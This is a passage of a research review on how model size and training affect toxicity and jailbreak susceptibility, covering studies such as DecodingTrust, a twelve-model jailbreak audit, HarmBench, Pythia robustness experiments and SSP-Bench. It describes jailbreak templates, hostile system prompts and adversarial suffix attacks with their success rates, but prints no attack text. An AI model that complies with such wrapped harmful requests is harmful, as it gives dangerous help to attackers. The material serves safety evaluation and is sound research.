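Training can greatly affect toxicity even among models of the same size. The study's appendix reports results from the same test for six open models with about 7B parameters each. With the hostile system prompt and nontoxic prompts, Vicuna-7B, which its developers trained on conversations shared by ChatGPT users, had an expected maximum toxicity of about 0.91. GPT-4, which is presumably many times larger, had the same score. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had given extensive safety training, scored 0.18, barely above its 0.14 with the benign system prompt. The other four scored between 0.49 and 0.74. The range among the six models was nearly five times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

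### The same design on open models in 2026

Zhang and colleagues reused the *DecodingTrust* prompts on open models, whose sizes are public, but without hostile system prompts. Kini, Reddy and colleagues used several versions each of benign, adversarial and "non-toxic" system prompts in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (June 2026). The non-toxic ones forbid toxic text even if the user asks for it. The study used only the 1,200 toxic prompts, so it did not measure replies to harmless ones.

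They tested whether training a model to reason, by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, weakens its earlier safety training. They compared five ordinary instruction-following models with reasoning models derived from the same families, ranging from 1.5B to 14B parameters, and scored only the final answers. With benign system prompts, the ordinary models had an average toxicity of 17.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 41.9 for models trained on written examples of reasoning, 31.4 for models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and 20.3 for models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Forbidding toxic text lowered the average for the models trained on written examples only slightly, to 40.9.

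These figures are averages over all replies, so they cannot be compared with the worst-case *DecodingTrust* scores. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave toxic replies 3% of the time in this study with benign system prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a 63% toxicity probability for the same model on toxic prompts.

Three of the model series that Kini and colleagues tested include models at 1.5B, 7B and 14B, although they did not set out to study size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct is the ordinary series. The s1.1 models were trained on written examples of reasoning, and the R1-Distill-Qwen models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average toxicity.

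| Series | Parameters | Benign | Adversarial | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 1.5B | 11.9 | 27.5 | 10.5 |
| | 7B | 32.6 | 57.4 | 27.6 |
| | 14B | 27.4 | 57.7 | 18.0 |
| s1.1 | 1.5B | 40.4 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| | 7B | 41.2 | 47.2 | 40.5 |
| | 14B | 44.3 | 57.0 | 40.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B | 23.3 | 36.4 | 18.0 |
| | 7B | 15.7 | 46.4 | 10.8 |
| | 14B | 22.4 | 47.7 | 13.5 |

Toxicity under adversarial system prompts rises with model size in all three series, although in two nearly all the increase occurs between 1.5B and 7B. This agrees with the finding for GPT-4, but here the model sizes are known and the scores are well below the maximum.

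The benign column gives little evidence that larger models are less toxic in ordinary use. In Qwen2.5-Instruct, toxicity nearly triples between 1.5B and 7B and then falls only slightly. In the s1.1 series, it rises a little with each increase in size. From 1.5B to 7B, only the R1-Distill series becomes less toxic under benign prompts and more toxic under adversarial ones, and at 14B its benign score is almost back to its 1.5B level.

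If larger models follow instructions more closely, as *DecodingTrust* suggests, they should also respond more to an instruction to be polite. The non-toxic system prompts test this prediction. In Qwen2.5-Instruct, they reduced toxicity by 12% at 1.5B, 15% at 7B and 34% at 14B, relative to the benign prompts. In R1-Distill-Qwen, the reductions were 23%, 32% and 40%. The s1.1 models hardly responded, but the largest responded most, with a reduction of 8%. Larger models in these series were easier to steer towards both politeness and abuse, as the explanation predicts.

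The evidence for a size effect is still narrow. All three series build on Qwen2.5 models, so they are closer to one family than to three independent ones. As with Pythia, the smallest models may have scored low because they wrote weak continuations. The study also left out 70B models because of the computing power required.

Outside these series, training again mattered more than size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 8.1 with both benign and adversarial system prompts, so the hostile instructions had no effect on average. The version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, also with 8B parameters, scored 50.1 with adversarial prompts. Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on had the highest adversarial score in the study, 69.6, though it is less than a third the size of the largest models tested.

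## Twelve models given the same requests plain and inside jailbreak templates

Pal's audit of twelve models contradicts the second half of the size claim, that larger models comply more with adversarial instructions. In both families tested at several sizes, the largest model complied with far fewer requests inside jailbreak templates than the smallest. The templates made every model much more likely to comply, and they multiplied the odds by broadly similar factors at every size. The large models complied less with the templated requests mainly because they complied much less with plain ones. However, three other studies that compare sizes within families do not show the same steep fall, and some of their figures rise with size.

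### The audit and its main result

Pal took the requests from two public collections, AdvBench and the *HarmBench* test set (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The five categories of harm were cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment, and topics close to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The jailbreak templates came from JailbreakV-28K, a dataset of ready-made attacks, and from a collection of jailbreaks that users had shared online. A classifier judged the 800 replies from each model, and one person rechecked 10% of them.

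| Model | Parameters | ASR, plain | ASR, wrapped | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 48.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 |
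| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1.8% | 12.0% | 10.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 11.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 7.6 |

ASR on wrapped requests falls with each increase in model size in both families, and each drop is larger than the sampling error. The decline appears in more than one kind of harm. Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 88.3% of the wrapped cybercrime requests and 54.4% of the weapons-related ones, compared with 53.2% and 25.2% for the 7B model.

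The twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on plain requests as on requests inside jailbreak templates, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Testing with plain requests alone would therefore have identified the safer models but greatly understated how often each model fails under attack.

### How much wrapping adds

In percentage points, wrapping seems to affect small models far more than large ones. It added 59.0 points to the ASR of Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 10.8 to that of Qwen2.5-72B. But the two models started from different levels, and the same influence moves a rate by fewer points when the rate is close to zero. Pal therefore compares odds, the probability of compliance divided by the probability of non-compliance. The log-odds shift is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds:

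**s = ln( p₂ / (1 − p₂) ) − ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) )**

where p₁ is the ASR on plain requests and p₂ the ASR on wrapped ones. Raising e to the power s gives the factor by which wrapping multiplied the odds.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| Odds, plain | 0.118 ÷ 0.882 = 0.134 | 0.018 ÷ 0.982 = 0.0183 |
| ASR, wrapped | 70.8% | 12.6% |
| Odds, wrapped | 0.708 ÷ 0.292 = 2.42 | 0.126 ÷ 0.874 = 0.144 |
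| Odds multiplied by | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Log-odds shift | 2.90 | 2.06 |

Much of the difference in percentage points comes from the models' starting rates. If wrapping had multiplied the small model's odds by only 7.9, as it did for the large model, the small model's ASR would still have risen 39 points, from 11.8% to about 51%, compared with the large model's rise of 10.8 points. Simple ratios mislead in the other direction. The small model's ASR rose sixfold and the large model's sevenfold, but a rate starting at 11.8% can't rise more than 8.5-fold, while one starting at 1.8% can rise more than 55-fold.

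The shifts range from 1.73 to 2.90 across the twelve models, so wrapping multiplied the odds by between 5.7 and 18.1. Qwen2.5-0.5B has by far the highest factor, 18.1, and the other eleven lie between 5.7 and 10.9. The factors for the safest models are imprecise because very few plain requests succeeded, about seven out of 400 for Qwen2.5-72B. The 95% interval for that model's factor runs from about 3.5 to 17.5, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate difference between sizes.

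The average shift was 2.33 for the six models below 8B parameters and 2.00 for the other six, so the small models were, if anything, slightly more affected. The audit therefore doesn't support a weaker version of the size claim, in which larger models comply less overall but lose more of their caution when the request is inside a jailbreak template.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The gap of 0.33 between those two averages may come from errors by the judge. Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.7, and that interval covers only sampling error. Pal tests how far misjudged replies could account for the gap. Suppose a judge recognises a share *se* of the replies that really comply and wrongly flags a share *fp* of those that do not. If the true success rate is p, the judge will report

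**observed ASR = se × p + fp × (1 − p)**

and solving for p gives

**p = (observed ASR − fp) ÷ (se − fp)**

With se at 90% and fp at 1%, the ASR of Qwen2.5-72B on plain requests drops from 1.8% to 0.9%, because false alarms would account for about four of its seven successes. Its wrapped ASR barely changes, from 12.6% to 13.0%. Since the starting odds are now about half as large, the shift grows from 2.06 to 2.80. The shift of Qwen2.5-0.5B grows much less, from 2.90 to 3.27, because a few false alarms matter little among 47 plain successes. The average shift becomes 2.59 for the small models and 2.56 for the large ones, so the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03.

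Pal assumed the two error rates rather than measuring them, so the correction shows how fragile the gap is but not its true size. A judge of this type had a false-positive rate of about 12% on its developers' validation set, though obvious refusals should be easier to classify than the cases in that set. If the rate here were above about 1.8%, every success on plain requests for the safest models could be a false positive, and their shifts would be undefined. The correction also applies the same error rates to all twelve models, though the rates probably differ between models.

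This correction changes the size trend much less than it changes the gap in shifts. The corrected ASR on wrapped requests is 78% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 13% for Qwen2.5-72B.

### Which parts of the trend are secure

The human check showed that the judge was least reliable where ASR was highest. Pal reports agreement between the judge and the reviewer as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and across the twelve models it fell as ASR rose (a correlation of −0.96). Small models also gave many more incoherent replies. As a stress test, Pal subtracted the share of incoherent replies from each model's ASR, as if the judge had wrongly counted every one of them as a success.

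| Model | Kappa | ASR, wrapped | Incoherent replies | ASR minus incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.71 | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

The subtraction nearly removes the gap between Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B, and it cuts the gap between the 1B and 3B Llama models from 12 points to under 5. The subtraction is deliberately harsh, but the judge did count some incoherent replies as successes. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ASR and the incoherent share total 101.9%, so at least 1.9% of its replies fell into both groups.

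The drop to the 70B and 72B models is still clear after the subtraction, but all the mismatches in Pal's design occur at this step, which weakens the finding. The models switch from compressed local versions to hosted ones, the randomness settings differ, and the Llama version changes. The hosting services may also add their own filters.

The steps between the smaller sizes do not have these problems, since both models in each pair came from the same version and ran locally with the same settings. However, these steps are the most exposed to scoring errors. Scoring errors cannot easily explain the rest of the trend, but the conditions there were the least closely matched.

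Some evidence suggests that compression and hosting are not the main cause. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested compressed versions of Qwen2.5 models and found them slightly harder to jailbreak than the originals. *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that compression did not clearly weaken Qwen2.5-1.5B. Neither study used Pal's compression method.

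Pal also tested whether the city a request came from made a difference and found no detectable effect. That test accessed Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B through a commercial service. Their average ASR across five cities was about 30% and 48%, respectively, compared with 25.4% and 51.2% when they ran locally. The comparison is rough because the location test used only attacks from JailbreakV-28K. Still, the hosted Qwen2.5-7B's ASR was far above the 72B model's 12.6%.

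### Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral

Two models depart clearly from the size trend. Phi-3.5-mini complied with about half as many wrapped requests as Qwen2.5-7B, a model nearly twice its size. Phi-3.5-mini's lead over models of similar size survives the stress test for incoherent replies, at 16.2% against 36.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 43.6% for Gemma-2-2B, although Pal concludes that it does not. The stress test does change its position relative to the large models, leaving it almost level with Llama-3.1-70B. Part of its advantage may come from decoding, because it was the only local model that always chose the most probable next token.

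Mixtral-8x7B did much worse than the 70B models, at 41.0%, though it falls between the 7B and 70B models if they are ranked by the parameters they use per token. Its training is a more likely explanation than its mixture-of-experts design, since DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design and reached only 12.0%. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the developer, Mistral, used no specific safety measures in training Mixtral. In their tests, it complied with 40% of plain requests of the standard kind, compared with 6% in Pal's audit. The two studies used different judges and only partly the same requests, but such a wide gap for one model shows the risk of comparing ASRs between studies.

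To investigate why Phi-3.5-mini held up better, Pal compared its internal activity with that of Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each model, Pal used 120 pairs of examples, each containing one refusal and one case of compliance. Pal recorded the final layer's activity at the last token, reduced it to two dimensions and looked for the line that best separated the two groups. The distance between the groups, measured as Cohen's d, fell from 6.78 on plain requests to 3.97 on wrapped ones in Phi-3.5-mini. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, so the groups overlapped almost completely.

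This fits the idea that jailbreak texts blur a small model's distinction between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. But the probe covered only two models, which differ in developer and training as well as in size. Pal proposes comparing Phi-3.5-mini with Llama-3.2-3B next, which would be more informative.

### Two broader studies of small models

The studies by Wang and Yi both found that many small models are vulnerable to attack, and Pal cites them as evidence that small models are easier to attack than large ones. However, their comparisons within model families mostly show larger models complying more with jailbreaks.

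Wang and colleagues tested 63 models from 135M to 7B parameters, in 15 families, on 70 harmful questions. They asked each question plainly and under seven kinds of attack. Nearly half of the models had an average attack success rate (ASR) above 40%, and the team found little correlation between ASR and size. One of the attacks inserted each question into five user-written jailbreak texts from the collection that Pal used for part of the audit. Of the 15 series in the results with more than one size, 13 had a higher ASR on this attack at their largest size than at their smallest. In the other two, the ASR barely changed.

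Yi and colleagues tested 13 models below 4B parameters and three of 7B or 8B. They conclude that safety improves with size, more so under jailbreaks than on plain requests. That conclusion relies on comparing models from different developers. Within the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the average attack success rate over five jailbreak methods rises with each increase in model size.

| Model | Pal, wrapped | Wang and colleagues, user-written jailbreaks | Yi and colleagues, average of five attacks |
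|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.6% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.8% | 14.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 17.7% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 31.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% | 40.6% | – |

The disagreement is greatest for the smallest models. Pal's figures differ from those of Wang and colleagues by about 11 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but by 56 points on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 58 on Llama-3.2-1B. Different judges, wrappers and decoding settings could all contribute. Incoherent replies alone can't explain the disagreement, because subtracting all of them still leaves Pal's figure for Llama-3.2-1B at 40.9%, more than five times as high as either of the other figures.

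Yi and colleagues found that several small models responded to attacks with meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt instead of refusing. The judge scored these phrases as harmless, which made the models look safe. In their Qwen2.5 results, ASR on plain requests fell from 7.9% at 0.5B to 0.8% at 3B, while ASR under attack rose from 34.3% to 50.4%. This fits the size claim, since the larger model was safer in ordinary use but more compliant under attack. The plain and attack tests used different sets of requests, so these figures do not give a log-odds shift comparable with Pal's.

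A later version of the study by Wang and colleagues separated general ability from size. Across 59 small models, higher scorers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, complied less with plain requests (a correlation of −0.71) but more under two sophisticated attacks (0.54 and 0.55). The team suggests that weaker models often fail to follow a long or complicated attack.

Training made a large difference even at a fixed size. The 2B version of MiniCPM, a model family from Tsinghua University, had an average ASR of 28.7% after training on example replies and 53.8% after a further stage, preference training. Wang and colleagues suspect that this stage rewarded helpfulness without including enough examples of refusal.

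### HarmBench and models from 7B to 70B

*HarmBench* is the main comparison for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods, including plain requests as a baseline, on 33 models and defences. Every model chose the most probable next token and wrote up to 512 tokens, which removes the decoding differences in Pal's audit. The researchers found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, whose models ranged from roughly 7B to 70B parameters. They found much larger differences between families, which they attribute to training data and methods.

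One test used jailbreak texts written by users, similar to those Pal used. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in that test on the 200 standard requests, which exclude requests for copyrighted text.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (7B, 13B, 70B) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen Chat (7B, 14B, 72B) | 28.4% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| Vicuna (7B, 13B) | 47.5% | – | 46.9% |
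| Baichuan 2 (7B, 13B) | 31.2% | – | 36.7% |
| Koala (7B, 13B) | 31.6% | – | 39.8% |
| Orca 2 (7B, 13B) | 51.9% | – | 54.1% |

No family shows a fall like the one from Qwen2.5-7B to 72B. Whether the attack success rate (ASR) rises or falls with model size can also depend on the attack. Qwen Chat's ASR under AutoDAN, which automatically refines jailbreak texts, fell from 62.5% at 7B to 31.5% at 72B, but its ASR under the user-written texts rose by 14 points.

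Mazeika and colleagues point out one exception, copyright requests. When asked plainly, Qwen Chat reproduced protected text for 4% of these requests at 7B and 26% at 72B. The team thinks the smaller models could not reproduce the text. For other requests, a clear attempt counts as compliance even if the result is wrong, so a lack of skill lowers the score less.

Pal offers four possible reasons for the disagreement with *HarmBench*: fixed templates instead of optimised attacks, much smaller models, mixed Llama versions and different decoding settings. The use of fixed templates is a weak explanation, because the user-written texts in *HarmBench* were also fixed. Model size and mixed Llama versions can't explain the Qwen results, since both studies include a 7B and a 72B model and all of Pal's Qwen models are version 2.5.

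Differences in decoding, hosting and the age of the models could still explain some of the fall from 51.2% to 12.6%. Alibaba released the Qwen Chat models in 2023 and Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and in between it may have improved the safety training of its largest model more than that of its smaller ones. Running Qwen2.5-7B and 72B on the same service with the same settings would show how much of the fall comes from the models themselves.

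## Models trained alike at several sizes

When researchers hold the training recipe fixed and vary only size, larger models do not reliably resist attacks better. Larger models do seem to gain more from the same safety training, which is evidence against the second half of the size claim. These findings come mainly from two studies, one mostly of classifiers, which sort text into categories, and one of chat models with at most 1B parameters. The chat model study also found that retraining a model on the same data changes which jailbreaks work on it, a source of error that audits of released models cannot measure.

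### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, started from ten Pythia base models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained it on 20,000 labelled examples. The resulting classifiers have between 7.6M and 11.6B parameters. The team also used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. These provide a less controlled comparison, because Alibaba has not released the training data and the team estimates that the 0.5B model saw more text than the larger ones.

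The six tasks were to recognise spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. Classification suits a study of size because even tiny models can do some classification tasks well. The smallest Pythia classifier labelled 98% of unattacked emails correctly, and the largest 99%. A classifier's answer is also either right or wrong, so the study needed no judge for these tasks and had no incoherent replies to score.

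Each attack added a short string of mostly meaningless tokens to the input. One attack chose the tokens at random, and two others searched for tokens that pushed the model towards the wrong label. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This measure excludes inputs that the model already got wrong, so that its ordinary errors don't count as vulnerability to the attack.

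In models without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the success rate of one search attack fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, the rate was higher for the 6.7B model than for the 124M model. On word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

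In one test closer to a jailbreak audit, Howe and colleagues put harmful requests to the Qwen2.5 chat models, which Alibaba had trained to refuse them, and counted only requests that a model refused before the attack. ASR fell with each increase in size from 0.5B to 14B. Before the attack, the 0.5B model refused only 56% of the requests, compared with 98% for the 14B model. The small model was therefore probably tested on the requests it refused most readily, which should have lowered its ASR. The fall in ASR with size agrees with the direction of Pal's results for Qwen2.5 and disagrees with those of Wang and Yi, whose teams used other attacks.

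### Training on attacked examples

The researchers suspect that the chat models became more robust with size because they had received safety training. To study such training under controlled conditions, they used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs paired with their correct labels. In each round, they attacked the current version of the model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed level or rose.

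Five rounds cut ASR from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation overall. The cost of training is roughly

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model ten times as large therefore costs about ten times as much per round, and it would come out cheaper only if it needed less than a tenth of the rounds. Finding the attacked examples also costs more, because the search has to run the larger model.

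A larger model therefore helps more when attacked examples are limited, perhaps because people have to write them, since it learns more from the same set. When computing power is the limit, a smaller model can go through many more rounds of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that large and small models improved at similar rates, so size did not widen the gap in robustness, though models that were more robust before adversarial training kept their lead.

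Larger models stayed more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training against attack strings at the end of an email, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the string was 90% of the way through, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string was at the start, no model was reliably robust. Larger size also did not help when the training attack was weak. Training on random tokens reduced a stronger attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models improved less. The team suspects that the small models learned a simple rule for spotting odd endings, which the large models did not need.

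### When attackers and defenders both spend more

An attacker with more computing power can search longer for a string that works, and a defender can train for more rounds. Howe and colleagues compared the two by estimating how much an attacker must spend to succeed on 2% of inputs after a given amount of adversarial training. On a logarithmic scale the relationship is close to a straight line, which corresponds to

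**A = k × Dˢ**

where A is the attacker's computation, D is now the defender's, k is a constant for each model and s is the slope of the line. At a slope of 1, an attacker would have to match every doubling by the defender. The measured slopes were below 1 at every model size. With an invented slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides doubled their spending, the attacker would therefore gain.

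That advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues conclude that, if the trend continues, attacking large enough models could eventually take more computation than defending them. This extrapolates from one kind of attack and one kind of defence. It also assumes that computation is the main limit on attackers, which isn't true of those who use the published jailbreak templates in Pal's audit, since anyone can copy them for free.

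### Variation between training runs

The Pythia experiments could not show how much of the unevenness came from chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same project, reported that random differences in training could outweigh a twofold change in size, and sometimes a tenfold one. Even versions of one model saved at nearby points late in its training differed noticeably. But EleutherAI had trained each of these Pythia sizes only once, so the team could not compare separate full training runs.

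Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used DataDecide, a public collection that includes three 1B training runs on each of 25 datasets. The three runs on a dataset differ only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the text. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 aligned models. The safety training started with published examples of good replies, including refusals, and then used preference training.

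Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. A rule-based check removed incoherent replies, such as repetition or echoes of the prompt, and a judge model labelled the rest as refusals or not. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is

**vulnerability = replies that do not refuse ÷ coherent replies**

If two of the 20 replies were incoherent and nine of the other 18 did not refuse, vulnerability would be 0.5. A model's vulnerabilities across all the prompts show which jailbreaks work on it, and the correlation between two models' vulnerabilities shows how far they share weaknesses.

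Twenty replies give only a rough estimate, so the results of even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The team therefore divided each correlation by √(ρₐρᵦ), where ρₐ and ρᵦ are the two models' reliabilities, meaning how well each model's results from one half of its replies agree with those from the other half. In one set of twelve models, the reliabilities were about 0.945. The correction raised an observed correlation of 0.930 between models from the same run to 0.930 ÷ 0.945 = 0.984, and one of 0.767 between models from different runs to 0.81.

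The table gives the results for all 150 models. A prompt counts as reliable for a model if at least 90% of the model's coherent replies to it are not refusals. The last column covers pairs of jailbreak templates where one beat the other by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model. It gives the share of those pairs whose order reversed on the second model.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts still reliable on the second model | Template order reversed |
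|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Dataset, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating the safety training barely changed which jailbreaks worked, but repeating the original training on the same data changed it considerably. Changing the data as well made little further difference. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same in 67% of model pairs from the same original training run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

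The random seed does not explain this. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and order of text. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out calculations were enough to make the runs diverge. After safety training, models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for models built on one run.

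Errors by the judge could have inflated the result, since models from the same run write similar replies and the judge might misread them in the same way. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models without seeing the judge's labels. Models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.156 on the human labels and 0.203 on the judge's (without the correction for noise). Four models is a small sample, but the judge's errors do not seem to explain the whole result.

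### What this means for audits with one model per size

An audit that tests one released model at each size compares single training runs. If a template works on the 7B model and fails on the 70B model, size may be the cause, but another training run of the 7B model might also have resisted it. This uncertainty matters most for audits that use only a few templates, and for claims that large models are more vulnerable to one kind of attack and small models to another.

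Average success rates vary less than results on single jailbreaks, and the data had a larger influence on them. After correcting for the judge's errors, Chang and colleagues attribute about 49% of the variation in average vulnerability to the dataset, 32% to the training run and 19% to the order of the safety examples, though all three estimates have wide margins of error. When they compared two datasets using one model from each, the ranking was the opposite of the one from six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

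In their data, a single model's average typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the average across many models trained on the same data. The typical error in the difference between two single models is √2 times as large, or about 4.9 points. Variation in training therefore becomes an unlikely explanation only when a gap exceeds roughly 10 points.

That threshold comes from 1B models and one safety recipe, so it is only a rough guide to other audits. Pal's fall of 38.6 points between Qwen2.5-7B and 72B is far above it. The fall of 11.8 points between the 1B and 3B Llama models barely exceeds it, even before allowing for scoring errors. In the *HarmBench* test with user-written jailbreaks, the smallest and largest models differed by less than 10 points in every family except Qwen Chat, which rose 13.8 points, so many of the small differences in such tables may not be meaningful.

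Testing more prompts does not solve this problem, because it only measures the same run more precisely. Training three separate models per dataset reduced the typical error in the average from 3.44 points to 1.99. By the team's formula, reducing it to one point would take twelve models per dataset. Auditors of commercial models rarely have even two models of the same size, because developers normally release one run per size.

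### The same safety training at 150M, 300M and 1B

Chang and colleagues also repeated the experiment at two smaller sizes on one dataset. Each size had three training runs. They gave four copies of the model from each run the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced twelve models per size.

| | 150M | 300M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vulnerability | 0.784 | 0.703 | 0.491 |
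| Prompts never refused | 15.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% |
| Prompts always refused | 0.0% | 0.7% | 11.6% |

Mean vulnerability fell by 29 points from the smallest size to the largest, far more than it usually changes when a 1B model is retrained. The main finding, that models from different runs fail on noticeably different jailbreaks, held at all three sizes.

The judge inflated the absolute values because it often labelled refusals as compliance. Correcting for this reduced the average over the 150 models with 1B parameters from 0.528 to 0.278. The human checks covered only 1B models, so the size of the error at 150M is unknown. For the error to explain the whole fall from 150M to 1B, the judge would have to be wrong on about two-thirds of the replies it marked as non-refusals at 150M, whereas it was wrong on a little under half at 1B. That is possible but would mean the judge was much less accurate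 at 150M.

The coherence check also misses fluent replies that misunderstand the request. These replies count as failures to refuse and are probably more common in small models. The figures therefore show that refusals became more common with size, but they are a weaker measure of how much harmful help each model gave.

Training also differed across sizes. The 150M model has about one-seventh of the 1B model's parameters, but its planned computing budget was about one-fiftieth as large. By the formula for training compute, it was trained on about one-seventh as much text. Some of the smaller runs continued past their planned length, so the versions tested may have been at different stages of training. The preference data came from work on another 1B model, and the team used the same published settings at every size, which may have suited the 1B models best. The fall from 0.784 to 0.491 therefore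 combines the effects of more parameters, more text and possibly better-suited safety training.

### Size alone and size with safety training

The Pythia classifiers are still the best evidence on the effect of size alone, because all of them were trained on the same text. Their results contradict any general rule that larger models are safer or easier to attack. But the attacks used meaningless strings, which contain no instructions, so they cannot test whether larger models comply more because they follow instructions better. Classifying an email also differs from open conversation, where a model can refuse, help partly or misunderstand.

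Chang's jailbreaks do contain readable instructions, and the larger models refused them more often. Models of every size learned from the same safety examples, and the larger classifiers also had an advantage under that condition. Together, the two studies suggest that a larger model is likely to learn more resistance to attack from the same safety examples. They do not show that this advantage continues in chat models of 70B or more. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1B because their design needs several complete training runs, and they cite 7B runs from another project that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

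## Tests in which larger models comply more

Several tests of released models support the claim that larger models comply more with adversarial instructions. The clearest result is from Google's Gemma 3 family, whose 12B and 27B models gave harmful replies more than twice as often as the 1B model. But the same benchmark shows no such rise in two other families, and some studies suggest that small models look safer partly because they can't carry out the instructions in an attack.

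### Gemma 3 in SSP-Bench

Many models now score close to 100% on older safety tests, and the test prompts may have been in their training data. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) therefore built *SSP-Bench* by having a language model write new harmful requests, drawing on records of real incidents and earlier collections of harmful prompts. Of the 1,768 requests, 830 came directly from this material, and 938 were reworded versions with the same harmful purpose. The published examples are short and much closer to plain requests than to the long jailbreak texts in Pal's audit.

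The team chose these requests from 4,656 candidates, giving the most weight to ones that divided a panel of other models. They measured this as

**separability = p × (1 − p)**

where p is the share of panel models that replied safely. The value is 0.25 when half of the panel replies safely, 0.09 when nine in ten do, and zero when all the models agree. Choosing requests in this way probably makes the differences between models larger than they would be on a random sample of harmful requests. It gave the small Gemma 3 models no obvious advantage, since the panel contained no Gemma 3 models.

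OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an open model built to classify harmful text, labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Refusals and harmless answers both counted as safe. The table gives the results for Gemma 3, along with results from other tests of the same models.

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, all requests | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| Unsafe replies, deception | 6.2% | 9.1% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
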